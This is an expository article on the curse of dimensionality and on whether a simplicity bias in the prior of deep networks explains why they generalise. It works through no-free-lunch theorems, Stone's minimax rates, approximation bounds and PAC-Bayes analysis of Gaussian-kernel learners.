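# The curse of dimensionality and the simplicity prior of deep networks

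## The question and the terms it needs

The curse of dimensionality is the steep, often exponential growth in the number of examples a flexible learning method needs as the dimension of its inputs increases. The dimension d of an input is the count of numbers that describe it. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has d = 3,072. Many statistical methods that work well with a handful of dimensions fail with thousands. Deep neural networks, the models behind current image recognition and chatbots, still work with thousands of dimensions, even though they are flexible enough to fit almost any data.

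Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) proposed one explanation in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They argued that a network is strongly biased towards simple functions before any training, and that the older flexible methods are not. If the functions people want machines to learn are also mostly simple, this bias should help networks learn them. The argument has several parts, each of which could be wrong on its own, and stating them requires defining some terms.

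### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, a learner receives a training set S of m examples. Each example pairs an input x with its correct output y, and the inputs come independently from one source, such as a post office's stream of scanned envelopes. The target function is the rule that links inputs to correct outputs. The learner uses S to produce its own function, and the generalisation error, ε, is that function's error on new inputs from the same source. In classification, where the output is one of a few labels, ε is the probability of a wrong label, so a digit reader that gets 3 of every 100 new scans wrong has ε = 0.03.

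A model is expressive if it can represent almost any function on its inputs, including one that fits random labels. A network that can reproduce labels assigned to photographs by coin toss is expressive, unlike a straight line fitted to a cloud of points. Zero training error therefore proves little about an expressive model, because it could have reached zero on random labels too.

A deep neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear operation. Training usually means stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the weights in small steps that each lower the error on a small batch of examples. Valle Pérez and colleagues call the map from a network's weights to the function those weights compute the parameter-function map. It is many-to-one. For example, swapping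 two units in a layer along with all their connections changes the weights but not the function.

Most of the older flexible methods are non-parametric, meaning that their effective number of parameters grows with the data. The simplest is nearest neighbours, which stores all m examples and gives a new input the label of the closest one. Kernel methods instead use a graded measure of closeness, a function k(x, x') called a kernel that sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs should agree. For example, the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x'‖² / 2λ²) is near 1 for inputs much closer together than the length λ and near 0 for inputs much farther apart.

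A Gaussian process uses a kernel to define a probability distribution over functions. The outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and the kernel gives their covariances. With mean zero, the probability density of outputs y₁, …, yₙ at inputs x₁, …, xₙ is proportional to exp(−½ yᵀK⁻¹y), where K is the matrix of kernel values k(xᵢ, xⱼ). For example, if the function is the temperature at each point on a map and the kernel is Gaussian with λ set to ten kilometres, neighbouring villages have similar temperatures with high probability, while the temperatures of towns a hundred kilometres apart are almost independent.

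### Priors and inductive bias

The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a learner gives to each function before it sees data. A Gaussian process has one by construction. A neural network has one implicitly, because its training starts from random weights. If p(θ) is the distribution of those starting weights θ, then P(f) is the chance that weights drawn from it compute f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ,

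where the bracket equals 1 when the weights θ compute f and 0 otherwise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, use this definition, and a network with a single unit shows how it works. Let x be 0 or 1, and let the output be 1 when wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise, with w and b independent draws from the standard normal distribution. Four functions are possible: always 0, always 1, copy the input, and reverse it. Working out the angles between the regions of the (w, b) plane gives each constant function a probability of 3/8 and each of the others 1/8. Random weights need not give equal chances to all functions.

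If the learner must fit the training set S exactly, Bayes' rule gives posterior probability zero to every function that contradicts S and P(f)/P(S) to every function f that fits it. Here P(S), the marginal likelihood, is the total prior probability of all functions that fit S. Since P(S) is the same for all of these functions, their relative probabilities are the same as in the prior.

Such a preference is called an inductive bias. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell introduced the idea in 1980, and *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes his definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the training examples. The useful biases he listed included knowledge of the subject and of where the training data came from, and a preference for simplicity and generality. For a Bayesian learner, the prior plays this role. *The Principles of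 Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes inductive biases as the assumptions made about the desired function before any observations. Nearest neighbours has no explicit prior, but it is biased toward functions that stay constant around each stored example.

An inductive bias can limit the space of functions a learner searches, or it can make the learner prefer some functions over others. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the first kind. If the space is too large, the learner fits noise, and if it is too small, it fits nothing well. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) recommends the second, softer kind, which keeps a very flexible space and prefers the simpler solutions among those that fit. According to the Oxford argument, neural networks have this soft kind of bias, because they can express nearly every function but give some vastly more probability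 than others.

In the bias-variance trade-off, statisticians use "bias" in a different sense. If we train the same method on many fresh training sets and average its predictions at each input, the bias is the gap between that average and the truth, and the variance is the scatter of the individual predictions around the average. For squared error, the expected error is the squared bias plus the variance plus the noise in the data. Mingard and colleagues point out in their supplement that no equally neat sum exists when error is measured by counting wrong labels. Statistical bias is a kind of error, so less of it is better, whereas inductive bias is a preference for some functions over others. A strong inductive bias can reduce both statistical bias and variance if it favours the right functions. *How to Shift Bias*, a study of how learners might adjust their own biases, distinguishes the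 strength of an inductive bias from its correctness, because a strong bias is ideal if correct but does more harm than a weak one if wrong.

### Why a learner needs some bias

Training data alone does not single out one function, as a small example shows. Valle Pérez and colleagues ran their first experiments on functions with seven binary inputs and one binary output. Such a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 2⁷ = 128 possible input combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. If the training data gives the correct outputs for 64 of these combinations, the outputs for the other 64 remain free, so 2⁶⁴ functions, about 2 × 10¹⁹, still fit the data.

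Suppose the learner picks one of these functions uniformly at random. Whatever the target is, exactly half of the surviving functions output 0 on any given unseen input and half output 1, so the expected error on the unseen inputs is 50%. Only about 83 million of the surviving functions, fewer than one in 200 billion, make six or fewer mistakes on the 64 unseen inputs. More data would reduce the number of surviving functions without improving the guesses. After 127 examples, only two functions remain, and they disagree about the last input.

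(The 50% counts only inputs outside the training set. Over all 128 inputs, equally weighted, the error is 25%, because the learner has the other half by heart. With photographs, a new input almost never repeats a training example, and the two figures nearly coincide.)

The calculation fixed the target and averaged over the learner's choices. Turning it round gives the no-free-lunch theorem. Fix any learner at all, however clever, and average over targets. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through a version with three binary inputs that one can check by hand. Six of the eight inputs are in the training set, so four targets remain possible. Whatever the learner predicts for the two unseen inputs, it is entirely right for one of those targets, half right for two and entirely wrong for one. The average error is 1/2. The same holds for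 every training set that leaves some inputs out, hence also on average over all targets. In general, for two labels and an error that counts wrong labels:

*Averaged uniformly over all target functions, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside its training set, namely 1/2.*

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the original results in the 1990s. In the seven-input case, with the 64 training inputs fixed, any deterministic learner gets exactly 2⁶⁴ of the 2¹²⁸ targets completely right, one for each way of labelling the training set. Its inductive bias determines which ones. The learner must average slightly worse than chance over the remaining targets, but there are so many of them that the shortfall is only about 3 parts in 10²⁰. Mingard and colleagues note that a learner can therefore do very well on the simple functions while losing almost no accuracy,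 on average, across the huge number of complex ones.

The theorem's importance depends on the uniform average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following earlier critics, object that this average amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since it makes the label of every unseen input a fair coin flip regardless of the data already seen. They defend the weaker statement that every procedure that predicts from data alone does badly in some situation where another procedure does well. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, does not endorse the uniform average either, and treats it as a mathematical tool. Wolpert's lesson is that a learner must be aligned with the world. Its performance is an inner product of two lists indexed by all the target functions, one describing the learner and the other giving the probability of each target in the world. The world therefore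 has to be non-uniform specifically in a way that favours the learner.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argued that a universal bias toward simplicity can succeed on all structured problems, meaning those whose data can be compressed. Wolpert objects that arguments of this type assume a particular prior over problems, so it is unsurprising that some learners do better under it. These points are compatible. If the problems people care about are compressible, a simplicity bias is a good bet, but whether they are is an empirical question that no theorem about learners can settle. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) also treats this as the central question, and argues that these problems do share structure that suits neural networks.

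### The argument in four premises

The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length of its shortest description. No program can compute it in general, so researchers estimate it. For functions with seven binary inputs, Valle Pérez and colleagues write the 128 outputs as a string of zeros and ones and measure how well Lempel-Ziv, a standard compression method, shortens it. A string of 128 zeros is very simple, while a record of 128 coin tosses is almost certainly complex. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias toward functions with low K(f).

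1. Expressive learners whose priors have only a weak bias generalise poorly when d is large.
2. The prior of a neural network has a strong bias toward simple functions.
3. Training picks functions roughly in proportion to that prior.
4. The functions people want to learn are simple in the same sense.

Conclusion: neural networks generalise in high dimensions, where the older methods fail.

The main text of the 2018 paper supplies premises 2 to 4. The claim about the network's prior rests on a general result about random inputs to simple maps, and on experiments with randomly drawn weights, starting with the seven-input networks. The claim about training is needed because nobody trains a large network by drawing weights until a draw happens to fit, and SGD might favour different functions than random drawing does. The paper states its assumption informally: "Stochastic gradient descent samples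 the zero-error region close to uniformly", where the zero-error region is the set of weights that fit S exactly. If that holds, the chance that training returns a function f which fits S is close to P(f)/P(S). The paper gives the simplicity or structure of real-world targets as an expectation, saying there are many reasons to believe in it. The no-free-lunch theorem makes some assumption of that kind unavoidable.

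Valle Pérez and colleagues try to explain the bulk of generalisation, meaning why networks beat chance at all despite their flexibility. They leave aside how various techniques add a few percentage points of accuracy. Mingard and colleagues later called these the first-order and second-order questions. An objection that concerns only the last few points of accuracy does not count against Valle Pérez and colleagues' argument.

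The claim about older methods comes from Appendix I of the 2018 paper and has a different kind of support. The appendix starts from a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee that error is small when the prior gives the training labels enough probability. Enough bias of the right kind therefore implies good generalisation, so a learner that generalises badly must have too little of that bias. Since Gaussian processes and other kernel methods had done poorly in high dimensions, the appendix infers that their priors are weakly biased. It adds a rough counting argument for the Gaussian kernel, dividing the input space into cells of width λ. The inference applies to the priors these methods had, not to every method called "non-parametric", because the strength of a Gaussian process's bias depends on its kernel.

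Explaining the failures, though, requires the reverse implication, that a weak bias causes bad generalisation. A PAC-Bayes bound cannot show this because it is an upper bound on error, and the error can be low even when the bound is high. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave it to future work, suggesting a search for lower bounds on error to match the upper ones.

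## What the curse of dimensionality says and which learners it binds

Lower bounds on error existed in 2018, though not the kind that Valle Pérez and colleagues hoped for. Around 1980 the statistician Charles Stone proved that no learner can learn arbitrary smooth functions faster than a certain rate, and that rate becomes much slower as the dimension d grows. This is the most exact form of the curse of dimensionality for generalisation. The phrase also refers to the growth of volume, a peculiar behaviour of distances in many dimensions, and the number of parameters a model needs. A method can avoid one of these problems and still face the others.

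### Volume and distance

The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" in the 1950s while working on dynamic programming, a method that solves a chain of decisions by computing the best move from every possible state. If d numbers describe a state and each can take ten values, the table of best moves has 10^d entries. Similarly, cutting each side of the unit cube [0,1]^d into pieces of length 0.1 divides the cube into 10^d cells, which is 100 cells for a square and 10 billion in ten dimensions. A small colour photograph with d = 3,072 gives 10^3072 cells, so any collection of such photographs leaves almost every cell empty.

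Empty cells can cause errors for learners that need examples near a new input to predict its output. A learner that fits only linear functions does not need nearby examples. If the target is linear, d + 1 noiseless examples in general position determine it everywhere, even if all the other cells are empty.

A separate problem is that distances can become nearly equal in high dimensions. The squared distance between two random points in the unit cube is a sum of d independent terms, one per coordinate. Its average is d/6 and its standard deviation is about 0.2√d. For d = 3,072, the average is 512 and the standard deviation only 11, so almost all pairs of points are about equally far apart, and a point's nearest neighbour is hardly nearer than its farthest. This calculation assumes the coordinates are independent. If all 3,072 coordinates were copies of one random number, distances would behave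 exactly as they do on a line. Photographs fall somewhere in between, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. How much distances concentrate therefore depends on the distribution of the inputs as well as on d, and this concentration affects generalisation only for learners that rely on distances.

### How many parameters a function needs

A model cannot learn a function it cannot represent, so even before considering data, we can ask how many adjustable parameters it needs. The usual test class consists of all functions on the unit cube whose derivatives up to order s, called the smoothness, are at most 1 in absolute value. With s = 1, the function's slope along each coordinate is at most 1 in absolute value. Let ε be the largest gap on the cube between a function and the model's approximation of it. A learner that returned this approximation would have an average absolute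 error of at most ε on new inputs.

The classic lower bound comes from DeVore, Howard and Micchelli (1989), in *Optimal nonlinear approximation*. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) describes approximation as two steps. An encoder turns the function f into a list of W numbers, and a decoder turns those numbers back into a function. For a neural network, the encoder is the procedure that chooses the weights, and the decoder is the network itself. The bound, as Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, restates it, is:

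*If the encoder is continuous and the approximation error is at most ε for every function in the class, then W ≥ c ε^(−d/s), where c does not depend on ε.*

An encoder is continuous if a small change in f produces only a small change in the weights. With s = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is of order 10^d, the same as the number of cells above. They agree because a function with limited slope can still rise or fall independently in each cell, and the parameters must encode what it does in each.

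The bound allows any decoder, so it covers neural networks. Yarotsky proved that deep networks of ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for a weighted sum z, nearly reach the bound with about ε^(−d/s) ln(1/ε) weights. DeVore and colleagues had already shown that splines, which join polynomial pieces at movable points, are optimal in the same sense. *The Representation Power of Neural Networks* (2020) concludes that networks are optimal approximators of these functions even though they suffer from the curse.

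The continuity condition matters a great deal. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, give a striking example, the formula

θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos(⌊θ₃x⌋)),

where ⌊·⌋ rounds down to a whole number. With only three parameters, it comes as close as we like to any continuous function on [0,1]. The rounding cuts the interval into about θ₃ steps. The numbers cos 0, cos 1, cos 2 and so on have no whole-number relations among them, so some enormous value of θ₂ brings every step close to its desired height at once. A classical theorem of Kolmogorov and Arnold, which builds functions of many variables out of functions of one, extends the trick to any d with a fixed number of parameters.

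Nobody could train such a model. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) explains why using a similar case, a one-parameter family of functions that comes close to every function in a space. A tiny change in the parameter usually changes the output completely, so there is no workable way to choose the parameter. The three-parameter formula replaces a large number of parameters with a large number of digits in θ₂.

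Mao and Xu therefore count bits instead of parameters. For functions of smoothness s, the worst-case error (now a root-mean-square over the cube) cannot fall faster than B^(−s/d) when B bits describe the approximation, whatever the method and whether or not the encoder is continuous. Polynomials and many kernel methods reach this rate up to logarithmic factors. The error of certain very deep ReLU networks with N parameters falls as N^(−2s/d), twice the usual exponent. But small changes in the weights of these networks can change the output enormously, and in Mao and Xu's analysis each weight needs about N² bits. The network then needs about N³ bits in total, so its error falls only as B^(−2s/(3d)), more slowly than for polynomials. Mao and Xu note that a finer construction might improve this rate, but it could not beat B^(−s/d).

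ReLU networks also have a lower bound on the number of weights that does not require continuity. Yarotsky places N^d points in the cube, at least 1/N apart, and considers smooth functions that have either a small bump or nothing at each point. If a network can approximate each of these functions to within a third of a bump's height by changing its weights, it can reproduce every pattern of bumps. Known results show that a ReLU network with W weights can reproduce all patterns on at most about W² points, so W² must be at least of order N^d. Smoothness limits the bump height to about N^(−s), so ε is also of order N^(−s) and W ≥ c ε^(−d/(2s)). Dropping continuity therefore at most halves the exponent, and W still grows exponentially with d.

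### Why universal approximation does not answer the question

A common reply to the curse is that mathematicians settled the matter with the universal approximation theorem. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an online essay, gives the theorem in the following form. Let σ be any continuous function that is not a polynomial, applied to each unit separately. For every continuous function f on a closed and bounded region K of d-dimensional space, and every ε > 0, there is a network with one hidden layer,

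g(x) = C σ(Ax + b),

whose error |f(x) − g(x)| is below ε everywhere on K. Here A and C are matrices of weights and b is a vector of shifts.

The theorem is correct, but it puts no limit on the number of hidden units. The essay points out that the usual proofs in effect build a continuous lookup table, and that for arbitrary functions they need a number of units exponential in d. The theorem also does not set networks apart from other methods. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem gives the same guarantee for polynomials, but this does not imply that polynomials learn well from photographs.

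The theorem would not explain generalisation even with unlimited units, because it concerns which functions a network can represent, not how a learner finds the right one from m examples. As the example with seven binary inputs showed, a learner that can represent every function may still do no better than chance on unseen inputs.

The essay argues that the functions learned in practice must have special structure, because otherwise deep learning would be impossible. The conclusion is reasonable, but the 1989 bound supports it only if the trained weights depend continuously on the target function, and Yarotsky notes that the best weights in general do not, even for shallow networks. Stone's bound on the number of examples needed supports the conclusion better, because it makes no assumption about how a learner represents the function.

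### How many examples a function needs

In the sense that bears directly on generalisation, the curse of dimensionality is the growing need for examples as dimension increases. Petrini (2023) also defines it this way in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*.

Suppose each output is y = f(x) plus random noise, where f has smoothness s and the inputs spread over a d-dimensional region without gaps or pile-ups. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, found the minimax rate for this problem, the fastest fall of worst-case error that any learner can achieve over the whole class. In terms of squared error, it is

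squared error ≍ m^(−2s/(2s+d)),

where ≍ means "equal up to a constant factor".

Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, had proved the corresponding result for the value of f at a single point. A simple method reaches this rate. It predicts f(x) by fitting a polynomial by least squares to the training examples within a distance h of x. The polynomial differs from f by about h^s, which adds about h^(2s) to the squared error. The ball around x contains about mh^d examples, so the noise adds about 1/(mh^d). A larger h reduces the error from noise but worsens the fit. The two contributions are equal at h = m^(−1/(2s+d)), where each is m^(−2s/(2s+d)).

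To see why no learner can do better, divide the cube into cells of side h and place a smooth bump in each one, pointing up or down according to a coin toss. The smoothness condition limits a bump of width h to a height of about h^s, because taking s derivatives multiplies the height by h^(−s). About mh^d examples fall in each cell, and averaging them leaves a variance of about 1/(mh^d), so a learner can reliably tell the bump's direction only if h^(2s) is clearly larger than this. If h = m^(−1/(2s+d)), the two are equal, the direction in every cell stays uncertain, and any learner gets it wrong in some fixed fraction of cells. The squared error in those cells is about h^(2s), so the overall error is again of order m^(−2s/(2s+d)).

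*Black-Box Assisted Regression* (2026) makes the argument with many bumps rigorous using Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably anyone can identify one of many possibilities from noisy data. Stone's 1980 proof uses a single bump that shrinks as m grows, and shows that every method of deciding whether the bump is there fails with at least some fixed probability.

The hidden bumps recreate the no-free-lunch situation inside the class of smooth functions. Smoothness lets a learner generalize from an example only to points within a distance of about h, so the examples in one cell give no information about the bump in the next.

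With s = 1 the squared error falls as m^(−2/(2+d)), so halving it takes 2^((2+d)/2) times as much data:

| Input dimension d | Squared error falls as | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | m^(−0.5) | 4 times as much |
| 10 | m^(−0.17) | 64 times as much |
| 100 | m^(−0.02) | about 2 × 10^15 times as much |
| 3,072 | m^(−0.0007) | about 5 × 10^462 times as much |

A learner with 50,000 examples would need 3.2 million to halve its worst-case error in ten dimensions, and about 10^20 in a hundred dimensions.

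Removing label noise, which is already low in many machine-learning tasks, hardly weakens the curse. If we divide the cube into at least 2m cells, m examples leave at least half of them empty, and a learner cannot detect a bump in an empty cell, however accurate the labels are. The side of each cell is about m^(−1/d), so the squared error is at least of order m^(−2s/d). For s = 1, halving this bound takes twice the data at d = 2, 32 times at d = 10 and about 10^15 times at d = 100.

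All these rates describe how error changes once m is large, and they omit constant factors that may depend on d. They also apply to the worst function in the class, so a learner may do far better on the function it has to learn.

### What it can mean to avoid the curse

Stone's rate holds for every learner, including deep networks of any size and Bayesian learners with any prior. For each learner and each m, there is a smooth function on which the learner's error is at least of this order. Choosing a different prior changes which functions the learner does badly on, but no prior, including one that favours simplicity, avoids the curse for all smooth functions.

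A simplicity prior does badly on functions with no short description, which include most smooth functions in high dimensions. Dividing the ten-dimensional unit cube into cells of side 0.1 gives room for 10 billion bumps, and each pattern of bumps corresponds to a string of 10 billion bits. Fewer than one pattern in a thousand has a description at least 11 bits shorter than its string. A learner with a strong bias toward simple functions does badly on nearly all of these patterns, but this doesn't matter if they never come up in practice.

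Local polynomial fitting, an old non-parametric method with no preference for short descriptions, reaches the optimal rate over the class of all smooth functions. A deep network can match that rate on this class but cannot improve on it. If deep networks succeed in high dimensions where older methods fail, it must be because the targets belong to a smaller class or the inputs do not fill the d-dimensional space.

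One way to shrink the class of targets is to require more smoothness. The exponent depends on the ratio of d to s, so if s = d/2 the squared error falls as m^(−1/2) in any dimension, and halving it always takes four times the data. For the small photographs this would require control over derivatives up to order 1,536, which is hard to believe of a function that separates cats from dogs. Mao and Xu argue that the dimension-free rates known for some shallow networks, such as those Andrew Barron proved for networks with adaptive units, also come from a small class of targets rather than from the architecture. The class those results cover is about as small, in bits, as the class of functions with more than d/2 derivatives.

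Other approaches keep the smoothness assumption unchanged. *Sparse-Aware Neural Networks for Nonlinear Functionals* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists two common ones, assuming that the inputs lie near a surface of much lower dimension and putting stronger conditions on the target functions. One such condition is that the target is a chain of simpler functions, each of a few inputs. Petrini's thesis emphasises invariances, meaning changes to the input that leave the right answer unchanged, such as a slight shift of the object in a photograph.

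*Black-Box Assisted Regression* gives a clear example of a smaller class. The learner is given a fixed predictor, and the target lies within a root-mean-square distance δ of it. The lower bound on squared error is then of order min(δ², m^(−2s/(2s+d))), with the same s and d as before. If the predictor is good, δ² is the smaller term, and the learner can achieve it by returning the predictor unchanged. The improvement over Stone's rate therefore comes entirely from the information about the target that the predictor already contains. If δ is large, the bound is Stone's rate again.

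The 1989 bound on parameters also concerns only the worst case. *Deep Network with Approximation Error Being Reciprocal of Width* (2020) notes that the bound does not rule out that most functions of practical interest escape the curse, even with continuous weight selection. *Dimension independent bounds for general shallow networks* (2019) notes that the parameter count can avoid the curse through a different prior assumption about the target or a discontinuous choice of parameters. Only the assumption about the target also helps with the number of examples, because Stone's rate does not depend on choosing parameters continuously.

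A smaller class of targets does not help every learner, however. The function f(x) = x₁ is about as simple as a function of d variables can be, and a linear fit recovers it exactly from d + 1 noiseless examples in general position. With nearest neighbours, the closest of the m stored examples typically differs from the new input in its first coordinate by something of order m^(−1/d), so the error on this easy target falls as slowly with m as it would on a hard one.

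## Why kernels based on local similarity need so much data

Gaussian-kernel learners, like nearest-neighbour methods, measure closeness using all d coordinates, even when only one matters. In Appendix I of their 2018 paper, Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that such learners have too little bias to generalise when d is large. This argument is the main support for Premise 1, the claim that expressive learners with weakly biased priors generalise poorly in high dimensions.

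### How a Gaussian kernel predicts

Take a Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel k of length scale λ, and training inputs x₁, …, x_m with outputs y. Its average prediction at a new input x is

f̂(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with α = K⁻¹y,

where K is again the matrix of kernel values. The fitted function is a sum of m bumps, one centred on each training input and each about λ wide. The weights αᵢ make the sum pass through every training output. With a single example, the prediction is y₁k(x, x₁), which fades from y₁ to 0 as x moves away. Zero is the average of the prior, so far from the data the learner falls back on what it would have guessed with no data at all.

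For classification, suppose the label is the sign of the Gaussian process. Two inputs where the process has correlation k then share a label with prior probability ½ + arcsin(k)/π. This probability is 71% at distance λ, 54% at distance 2λ and 50.4% at distance 3λ. An example therefore gives almost no information about the labels of inputs more than two or three length scales away.

This learner is also expressive. *Deep Kernel Learning* (2015) points out that the learner's prior gives some probability to functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function.

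### Counting cells

Suppose the inputs fill a region of volume about 1, such as the unit cube. Appendix I divides the region into about (1/λ)^d cells of side λ and assumes that the label is constant within a cell and independent between cells. Each cell can take either label, so there are 2^((1/λ)^d) such functions. They are about equally likely and together have most of the prior probability.

With λ = 1/2, there are 1,024 cells at d = 10 and about 10^30 at d = 100. Even at d = 10, each of these functions has a prior probability of 2^(−1,024), or about 10^(−308). The kernel's prior still favours functions that are constant over short distances, but it is otherwise almost flat.

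The count is rough, and for a fixed λ it overstates the prior's bias. Two random points in the same cell are typically about λ√(d/6) apart, so the correlation between their labels is about exp(−d/12). This is 0.43 at d = 10 but about 0.0002 at d = 100, where labels are almost independent even within a cell.

### From small probabilities to a bound on error

To connect prior probabilities with error, Valle Pérez and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes bound. It applies to a learner that fits the training set S exactly and returns each function f that fits with probability P(f)/P(S). With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S,

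−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

Here ε is the average error of the functions the learner returns. The left side is close to ε when ε is small, and it equals ln 2, about 0.69, when ε is 50%.

The term ln(1/P(S)) on the right side measures how surprising the training labels are under the prior, and it is the only term that depends on the prior. δ is the risk we accept of drawing an unrepresentative training set. Reducing that risk adds little to the right side. With m = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, ln(2m/δ) is about 16, tiny next to m. Dividing by m − 1 turns the total surprise into an average per example.

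If the training labels have a surprise of b bits each, so that P(S) = 2^(−bm), then for large m the bound is close to ε ≤ 1 − 2^(−b). One bit per label gives a bound of 50%, and a tenth of a bit gives about 7%. A prior that makes the labels unsurprising therefore guarantees a low error, however many other functions the learner could represent.

If every training example falls in its own cell, each label has probability 1/2 whatever the other labels are. Then P(S) = 2^(−m), and the bound allows an error of 50%, the same as guessing. If several examples share a cell and the target is constant within cells, the first label in each cell has probability 1/2 and the rest have probability 1, so P(S) = 2^(−k), where k is the number of occupied cells. The table shows the results for 50,000 examples spread evenly over the cube, with λ = 1/2 and δ = 0.01.

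| Input dimension d | Cells | Occupied cells | Bound on error | Actual error in the cell model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1.4% | almost 0% |
| 15 | 32,768 | about 25,600 | 30% | 11% |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 48,800 | 49% | 48% |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 50,000 | 50% | 50% |

We can calculate the last column exactly because the model is simple. The learner has the correct label for every occupied cell and guesses in the empty ones, so its error is half the chance that a new input lands in an empty cell. At d = 100, the chance that any two of the 50,000 examples share a cell is about 10^(−21).

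In the cell model, the learner fails in high dimensions, and the proof does not require an upper bound. The remaining question is how well the model describes an actual Gaussian kernel on real data.

### Functions with many ups and downs

In *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* (2005), Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux studied Gaussian kernel predictors of the form b + Σᵢ αᵢk(x, xᵢ), a constant plus Gaussian bumps centred on training inputs. These include the Gaussian process prediction above and support vector machines (SVMs), a popular type of kernel classifier that usually places bumps on only some of the examples.

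In one dimension, the sum of a constant and n Gaussian bumps of equal width can cross zero at most 2n times. The same limit holds along any straight line through d-dimensional space, because each bump is a one-dimensional Gaussian of the same width along that line. If the correct classifier has to change its label 2n times along some line, the learner needs at least n bumps. It has at most one bump per training example, so it also needs at least n examples.

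The dimension d does not appear in this result, so Bengio and colleagues brought it in through the parity function, which takes d bits and outputs one label if the number of ones is even and the other if it is odd. Changing any bit changes the label, so the closest neighbours of every input have the opposite label. They proved that a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on possible inputs, plus a constant, needs at least 2^(d−1) bumps to get every input right. That means at least 64 examples for seven bits and about 537 million for thirty.

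A sum of 2^(d−1) Gaussian bumps centred on training inputs can compute the parity of d bits, using a positive bump on every input of even parity and a suitable negative constant. If the centres can lie anywhere, d + 1 bumps are enough. The difficulty therefore comes from centring the bumps on training inputs, not from their Gaussian shape. Bengio and colleagues also point out that parity extends to a smooth function on the whole cube that depends only on the sum of the coordinates, which suggests that the problem is not confined to binary inputs.

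Parity nevertheless has very low Kolmogorov complexity, since a program of a line or two computes it for any d. Bengio and colleagues observe that a learner that prefers short programs could learn it from few examples, while one that relies only on smoothness needs exponentially many. The 2018 argument relies on the same contrast.

*Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) restates the argument in terms of the "wrinkles" of the target function, which local learners use their examples to map out one by one. The number of wrinkles can grow exponentially with the number of interacting factors behind the data, at least when the learner works with raw inputs such as pixels. Nearest neighbours, decision trees and Gaussian SVMs need parameters or examples in proportion to the number of regions they distinguish. A network with N parameters can distinguish up to about 2^N regions,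 because each parameter affects many regions at once.

Like the universal approximation theorem, this comparison concerns only what a model can represent. The parity theorem proves that local kernels need impractically many examples to learn some functions with short descriptions, but it does not show that recognising a cat or a digit requires a function that varies as much as parity does.

### When a small marginal likelihood means a large error

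The PAC-Bayes bound is only an upper bound on error, so the 2018 paper left open whether weak bias causes poor performance. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) partly answered this question.

Their argument reveals the training labels one at a time. P(S) is the product of the probabilities that the learner gives to each correct label after seeing the earlier ones. Let pᵢ be the chance that the learner, after i examples, gets the next label wrong. Then

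ln(1/P(S)) = −ln(1 − p₀) − ln(1 − p₁) − … − ln(1 − p_{m−1}).

When pᵢ is small, −ln(1 − pᵢ) is close to pᵢ, so the sum is roughly the total error the learner makes as it learns. Valle-Pérez and Louis assume that pᵢ stays below some fixed number less than 1, which rules out a learner that is almost certain of a wrong label. Each term is then at most a constant times pᵢ, so P(S) can be very small only if the learner has made many mistakes.

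They also assume that the average error falls as a power law, ε ≈ c·m^(−α) with α between 0 and 1, as researchers often find. Adding up the errors and dividing by m gives a constant times ε. If the pᵢ do not vary too much, the constant is 1/(1 − α), or about 1.7 for α = 0.4 and 1.1 for α = 0.1. Under these conditions the bound has the same order of magnitude as the average error, so a small P(S) does mean poor generalisation.

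Without the power law, P(S) and ε are less closely related, because P(S) depends on the errors at every stage of learning, while ε measures only the error at the end. A learner that starts badly and improves quickly can have a lower P(S) than one that starts well and stops improving.

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) compares two Gaussian processes whose kernels differ in one shape parameter, set to 0.3 in the first and 0.001 in the second. On large training sets, the first generalises better, but the second has the higher marginal likelihood P(S) because predictions made from few examples contribute most to it. The paper also finds that choosing the length scale by maximising the marginal likelihood can make it too large and the fit too smooth. The prior with the higher marginal likelihood therefore need not generalise better.

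### Weak bias or the wrong bias

P(S) can be small for two different reasons. The prior may have a weak bias and spread its probability evenly over all labellings of the training inputs, so that each gets about 2^(−m). Or it may have a strong bias and put nearly all its probability on a few labellings that don't include the correct one.

A Gaussian kernel with a very large λ has an extreme simplicity bias, but of the wrong kind. If λ is a hundred times the width of the input region, the function values at all inputs are almost perfectly correlated, and the all-0 and all-1 labellings together have nearly all the prior probability. This bias fails whenever the data contain both labels in similar numbers.

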